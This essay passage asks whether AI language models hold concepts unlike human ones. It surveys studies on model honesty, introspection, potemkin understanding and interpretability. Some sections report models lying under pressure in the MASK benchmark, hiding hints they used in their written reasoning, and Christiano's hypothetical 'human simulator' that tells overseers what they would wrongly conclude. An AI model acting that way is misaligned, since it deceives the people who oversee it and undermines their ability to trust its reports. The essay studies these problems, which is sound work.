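People can check a translation of *txai* because they and the Cashinahua already recognise men, sisters and wives. DelRivo's essay for XLab is about a speaker who might have much less in common with us. The closest example so far is a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learns to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing. The usual method looks easy to apply to a language model because it answers questions fluently.

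DelRivo worries about alien concepts partly because an AI's goals refer to things in its own model of the world. An AI trained to accept correction from humans might behave very strangely if it stopped believing that humans exist. People also want to check how an AI reaches its decisions, which is harder if it reasons with concepts they lack. Even if the AI could explain itself, it could mislead them more easily.

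### Dogs, particles and pawns

There may be many ways to divide the world into concepts, and ours probably depend heavily on human needs and human brains. Other concepts might work better, especially for difficult scientific questions. If the world is very unlike our picture of it, an AI will move away from our concepts as its model of the world becomes more accurate.

DelRivo thinks these pressures matter little for everyday concepts such as dogs and tables. Once a system can reliably identify dogs, there may be no better way to do it than by the features people use, so a more advanced system has no reason to change. But people keep replacing their theoretical concepts. We have concepts in fundamental physics that the ancient Greeks lacked, while our concept of a dog is much the same as theirs. DelRivo therefore expects that an AI more capable than humans would invent unfamiliar mathematics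 and physics. It would probably also invent specialised concepts for its own tasks, as people invented the concept of a pawn for chess.

New concepts can require a lot of computation to use. Predicting a cannonball's path, for example, takes far more computation with quantum mechanics than with classical mechanics. But an advanced concept can also make a hard problem easy, and DelRivo expects the extra computation to matter less as systems become more powerful.

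The argument about dogs assumes that the system already picks out the same animals we do. A weaker system might sort most photographs correctly by features that no person would use, which would leave open whether it has our concept of a dog.

### Our words with other meanings

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed medical records, weather data, crime reports and social media posts into a data-mining system. It identifies a crucial factor and gives as examples several hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be a disease that nobody has named yet. Or it might fit none of our categories, and then we would struggle even to work out what sort of thing to look for.

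A system that writes fluent English could still be using our words with meanings of its own, much as Susan and Greg used the same letters for different games. If a system prints "Lucie is high risk", Cappelen and Dever think we need a further argument to show that the output means that Lucie is high risk.

Davidson's followers might reply that an interpreter can always find some translation. Cappelen and Dever answer that we might recognise that a system is sorting things intelligently even though none of our categories sorts them the same way. Davidson's method also starts from a speaker's beliefs and desires, and an AI may have nothing quite like them. These answers make alien contents seem possible, but they don't make them likely in a language model, which learns nearly everything from human text.

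DelRivo mentions two views on which an AI would share many of our concepts. According to the natural abstractions hypothesis, which John Wentworth has developed, basic features of the world lead almost any learner to the same concepts. On the other view, learning a language means acquiring the ontology that comes with it, so a system that has mastered English has our concepts.

Some recent evidence supports these views. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared models with people on several dimensions of meaning and found that larger models were more similar to people. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and models differed most from people on animacy, roughly whether something is alive. This difference matters because the distinction between living and non-living things is one of the main branches in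 Keil's tree of categories.

Models may also be growing more like one another. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Huh and colleagues that models move towards a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if they are trained on different kinds of data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić found much weaker evidence for this once they allowed for model size, but the models still tended to agree about which things are most similar to which. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two machines could agree on a distinction that no person makes.

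The evidence on the other side is strongest for abstract words. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties, such as sensory or social ones, that people and 21 models associate with words. On abstract concepts, the correlation between people and even the best models was only about 0.37, compared with about 0.92 between people. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, resembled one another more than they resembled people. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports a milder gap. Models rated sentences much as people did but agreed with them less about which sentences were alike.

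A low correlation of this kind doesn't prove that a model has a different ontology. The properties that come to mind when someone hears "justice" are part of what Burge called their conception of justice, and two speakers with different conceptions can still apply the word to the same cases.

If a language brings an ontology with it, we can also ask whose ontology it is. Americans give such different answers about penguins that Marti and colleagues found several versions of the concept. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) put the same kind of question to ten small language models, giving each one up to 1,800 invented identities with different ages, jobs and home towns. None of the models produced as much variety as real people, and models that developers had further trained to suit human preferences generally produced even less. A researcher who interviews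 a model under a thousand names therefore can't treat the answers as those of a thousand people. If the researcher applied the consensus model to them, they would mistake the resulting agreement for knowledge.

### What a model answers under pressure

Honesty is the easiest of the three preconditions to test. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to separate it from accuracy. A model that states a false belief is inaccurate but honest. By their definition, a model lies if it makes a statement that differs from what it believes in order to get someone to accept that statement.

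To find $B$, the researchers ask the model about a fact in a neutral way. One example from Scale Labs' *MASK* is whether living woolly mammoths can be found in San Diego Zoo. They ask the question three times, then ask two related questions, and count the model as having a belief if all the answers fit together. Separately, they give the model a task in which a false statement would be convenient, such as writing a press statement for someone with something to hide. A second AI model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims.

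Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 such cases. Among the ten models whose rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (27% of cases) and Grok 2 most often (63%). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Later models have done much better. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, honesty scores range from about 42% to 96%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95% when it reasons before answering. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45% for Code World Model, a coding model, and 88% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Since scores vary this much, low honesty isn't inherent to language models.

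The scores slightly overstate the models' honesty, because every response that isn't a lie counts as honest. Between 25% and 35% of responses are evasive or come from a model with no stable belief. If that range holds for a model that scores 96%, the model openly stated its belief in only 61% to 71% of cases.

It can also be hard to say what counts as a lie. Some tasks ask a model to continue a user's draft that already contains a falsehood, such as that George Washington Carver is best known for inventing peanut butter. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes an automatic lie detector that counted continuing such a draft as asserting the claim, while the benchmark's judge often labelled the model as not having committed itself. This disagreement accounted for 11 of the detector's 13 false alarms on these tasks. Newer tests cover other kinds of deception. For example, *One Probe Won't Catch Them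 All* (2026) describes Liar's Bench, which includes misleading by leaving things out.

The neutral questions, like Chagnon's private interviews, remove the occasion for lying. But Chagnon could ask several people who hadn't heard each other's answers. Here the "belief" is another verbal report from the same speaker, so a model that gave the same false answer in every setting would pass as honest. The test also leaves out disputed questions, because it needs checkable facts. A good score therefore gives us more reason to trust a model about mammoths than about whether persons or numbers exist.

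### Noticing a planted thought

An honest speaker can still be wrong about their own mind. Language models have learned from millions of pages where people describe their thoughts, so they can produce a convincing description whether or not it matches anything inside them.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, looked for cases where a description does match. He recorded a model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network, while it read text in capital letters, and subtracted its activations on a control text. The difference is a pattern that stands for something like "all capitals". He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting.

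Under the best settings, the two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. This is better than it sounds because false alarms were rare. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that there were none in 100 trials without an injection. But only the detection and the name are confirmed, and Lindsey warns that the model may have made up the rest, such as its remark that the thought was "overly intense".

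Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one in which people explained why they had chosen a photograph they had rejected. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's answer and then asked whether it had meant to write that. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. If he had also injected the pattern for "bread" beforehand, it answered that the word was intended. Its answer seems to have depended on some trace of its earlier state, although Lindsey had planted that trace.

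*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) proposes a simpler explanation. In Lindsey's trials, "someone has altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are always true together, so a model that could detect only the second would do just as well. Singh and colleagues added trials in which nobody altered the activations, but the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to tell the two cases apart. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because people outside Anthropic have no access to their activations.

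They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input text predicted the labels as well as the models did, so the models could have predicted them without examining their own activations.

This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's standard for people, under which a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. The results for models are mixed. According to Singh and colleagues, Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that a specially trained model predicted its own behaviour better than another model with the same information could. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Song and colleagues compared models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models gave those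 sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

Researchers also disagree about whether models can tell which concept has been injected. Lederman and Mahowald argue that models notice something odd but cannot identify it. But *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that, under some prompts, models' answers still carried information about which concept had been injected, even though the researchers had removed the injected pattern before asking about it.

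*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports perhaps the most useful recent result. The researchers trained models to make decisions for fictional characters with particular preferences. After enough of this training, some models could also describe the preferences accurately, although nobody had trained them to. In those models, deciding and describing shared more internal parts than in models whose descriptions were wrong. If this holds outside the experiment, researchers could use this overlap to check whether a self-report is trustworthy without already knowing the right answer.

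Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This is less reliable than the thinking aloud it resembles, which works so well with people. The survey reports that when researchers planted hints in a question, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

Lindsey tests only concepts that have a human description, because he has to be able to recognise a correct answer. Even a perfect score on his test therefore wouldn't show whether a model would notice, or could describe, a concept we have no word for.

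### A perfect definition and a bad rhyme

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that language models meet the language condition, although they seem to meet it better than any human informant because they can converse in dozens of languages. The researchers asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, and it did so correctly. But when they asked it to fill in a missing word in a poem that followed the scheme, it chose one that didn't rhyme. Asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly said no.

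The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. Models that defined a concept correctly still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met the researchers' requirements, and did equally badly when editing one. They were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether something was an example, compared with 50% for guessing.

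Mancoridis and colleagues explain why a person's definition of a concept is usually good evidence of whether they understand it. People who misunderstand what a haiku is normally do so in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will give the wrong definition and make the same mistake in their poems. Teachers can therefore choose a few questions that catch all the usual mistakes.

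To put this formally, let an interpretation $f$ of a concept mark every possible example or definition as right or wrong, and let $f^*$ be the correct one. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be all the interpretations that people actually have, including the mistaken ones. A set of questions $S$ is a good test for people if:

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*, \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F}_h$$

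In words, the questions would expose any misunderstanding that people have. But the guarantee covers only interpretations in $\mathcal{F}_h$. If a model can misunderstand haiku in a way that no person does, it may pass the test and still have the concept wrong. When we talk to a stranger, we also assume that any misunderstanding will be one that people have, because a person who clearly explains what a staircase is will almost certainly recognise one.

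The researchers call a failure of this kind a potemkin, after the fake villages of Russian legend. They didn't give the tasks to people for comparison, and instead offer examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make. People do sometimes recite a definition they can't apply, like the children who said the earth is round. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current models, but the reasoning about tests doesn't depend on them.

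A model that misapplies a concept may have a different concept, or no steady concept. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce examples and non-examples, and later asked the same models to classify them. They scored how often each model disagreed with itself, from 0 (never) to 1 (as often as if it were guessing). GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 failed almost equally often at producing examples (38% and 39%), but GPT-4o scored 0.64 for disagreeing with itself and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04.

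GPT-4o's concepts seem to have shifted from one question to the next, so a listener may have had little to record. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes were more consistent, as we would expect if its concept differed slightly from ours. But a model that understood a rule perfectly and miscounted syllables the same way each time would get the same score.

### A cat on the camera

Better questions won't help if an AI has learned to give the answers people expect. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described two ways a system could learn to answer questions about the world. A direct translator works out what is happening in terms of its own ontology, converts the result into ours, and reports it. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the available evidence, and reports that.

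Suppose the question $q$ is whether there is a cat in a room, and a person can see the room only on video. Let $s'$ be the situation as the AI represents it, $c$ the conversion from its concepts to ours, $v$ the video, and $h(v)$ what a person would conclude from watching it. The two answers are then:

$$\text{translator: } \text{Answer}(q,\, c(s')) \qquad\qquad \text{simulator: } \text{Answer}(q,\, h(v))$$

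| What is in the room | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | A cat | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| No cat | An empty room | "No" | "No" |
| No cat, and someone has hacked the camera | A cat | "No" | "Yes" |

The answers differ only in the last row, where the person is wrong. People train such a system by rewarding answers they judge correct, so they can't reward the translator for being right when they are fooled themselves. If they include such a case by mistake, they will reward the simulator. Simulation may also be easier to learn, because it requires a model of what people conclude from evidence but not a way to translate between two ontologies. Christiano presented this as a possible difficulty, not as a description of existing systems.

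Christiano hoped that small changes to the situation might expose a simulator. If the hacker's video had an obvious flaw, a person would realise that the camera was faulty, and the simulator's answer would suddenly change, even though almost nothing in the room had. He couldn't see how to turn this into a working method.

The simulator could be perfectly consistent, pass MASK's neutral questions, and describe a world of cats, rooms and people, all without lying in the ordinary sense. The resulting inventory would accurately record the questioner's ontology, which may differ from the simulator's own.

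A direct translator would also leave things out. If an AI's model of the world included bacteria and ours didn't, we would learn from the translation that Alice was ill but not what was making her ill, and we could learn about all the effects of bacteria on people without learning that bacteria existed.

### Reading a mind from the inside

Asking is usually the only practical method with human speakers, but with an AI, researchers can also inspect the network, as Lewis's imaginary interpreter could inspect Karl. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes working towards a "thought log", a running list of what a system believes, wants and considers probable. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning and 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win.

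Chalmers insists on whole propositions because a list of active concepts leaves out too much. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Likewise, finding the concept of a ghost inside a model wouldn't show whether the model believed in ghosts.

Existing methods can find parts of a model's ontology. To build a probe, researchers collect activations from known cases and train a simple classifier to tell them apart. In a model trained on the board game Othello, a probe could detect whether there was a black piece on a given square. When researchers changed the activations to indicate a white piece, the model's moves changed to match. This is good evidence that the model represents the board. But researchers have to choose each proposition beforehand and know when it is true, so a probe won't find a belief that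 nobody thought to look for.

A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network that represents a model's activations using many units, only a few of which are active at once. The largest one that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, though also to other bridges, and when researchers amplified it, the model talked about the Golden Gate Bridge obsessively. Just under half of the units seemed to have a meaning that could be put into words, but Claude itself interpreted them, which Chalmers finds somewhat questionable.

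The remaining units may be noise, but some may represent concepts that we lack. Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers would tend to miss those concepts. Probes need labels that people supply, and even when a method needs no labels, researchers usually judge it by whether people can name what it finds. If most searches begin or end with a human concept, we should expect them to turn up familiar things. Anthropologists' expectations can also shape what they find, though Keesing thought his colleagues looked too hard for the exotic.

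Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. If a network can be in $N$ states, there are $2^N$ ways to divide those states into two groups, far more than anyone could describe. Ten states already give 1,024. But as they acknowledge, nearly all these divisions are arbitrary and the network doesn't use them. The calculation allows for alien concepts but is not evidence that the network has any.

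To find real ones, they suggest looking for a pattern that recurs across many texts, changes the model's behaviour when researchers alter it, and doesn't fit any description people try. Researchers could identify the concept by its location and effects before they knew what it meant. Chalmers similarly allows that a thought log may need new notation for propositions that our language can't express. An inventory could include a concept identified this way, just as Rivers could have recorded what a healer did before he learned about the octopus.

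### Lessons for grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) taught a machine's concepts to people. They worked with AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without human games or advice. They extracted concepts from inside it that seemed to go beyond what chess players know, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied these positions, and all four got better at solving positions of that kind.

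Four people is a very small sample, but the result counts against the idea that people can't learn a concept they don't already have. The grandmasters learned from examples, as Kuhn thought readers learn the vocabulary of an old theory. Cappelen and Dever call this kind of solution "integration". They contrast it with an easier one, inventing a word such as "gloobish" and defining it as whatever the machine detects when its red light flashes. People can use that word immediately, but they don't learn from it what the machine detects.

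*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a way to check whether a person has learned a model's concept. The model could explain the concept in conversation, give examples and set quizzes. The researchers would then show the person new cases and compare the person's judgements with the model's. This check doesn't rely on a definition, and Mancoridis and colleagues' results suggest that relying on one would be a mistake. The model's judgements would come from its internal workings, not from what it says about them.

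The grandmasters had a great deal of help from concepts they already shared with AlphaZero. The board, pieces, rules and definition of winning were the same for both, so any new concept had to be about arrangements of familiar things. The researchers studying the shorter lifespans would have less help. However long they studied the patients, the birds and the spell of high pressure, they wouldn't know which features mattered, or what would count as getting the next case right, until they learned this from the machine.
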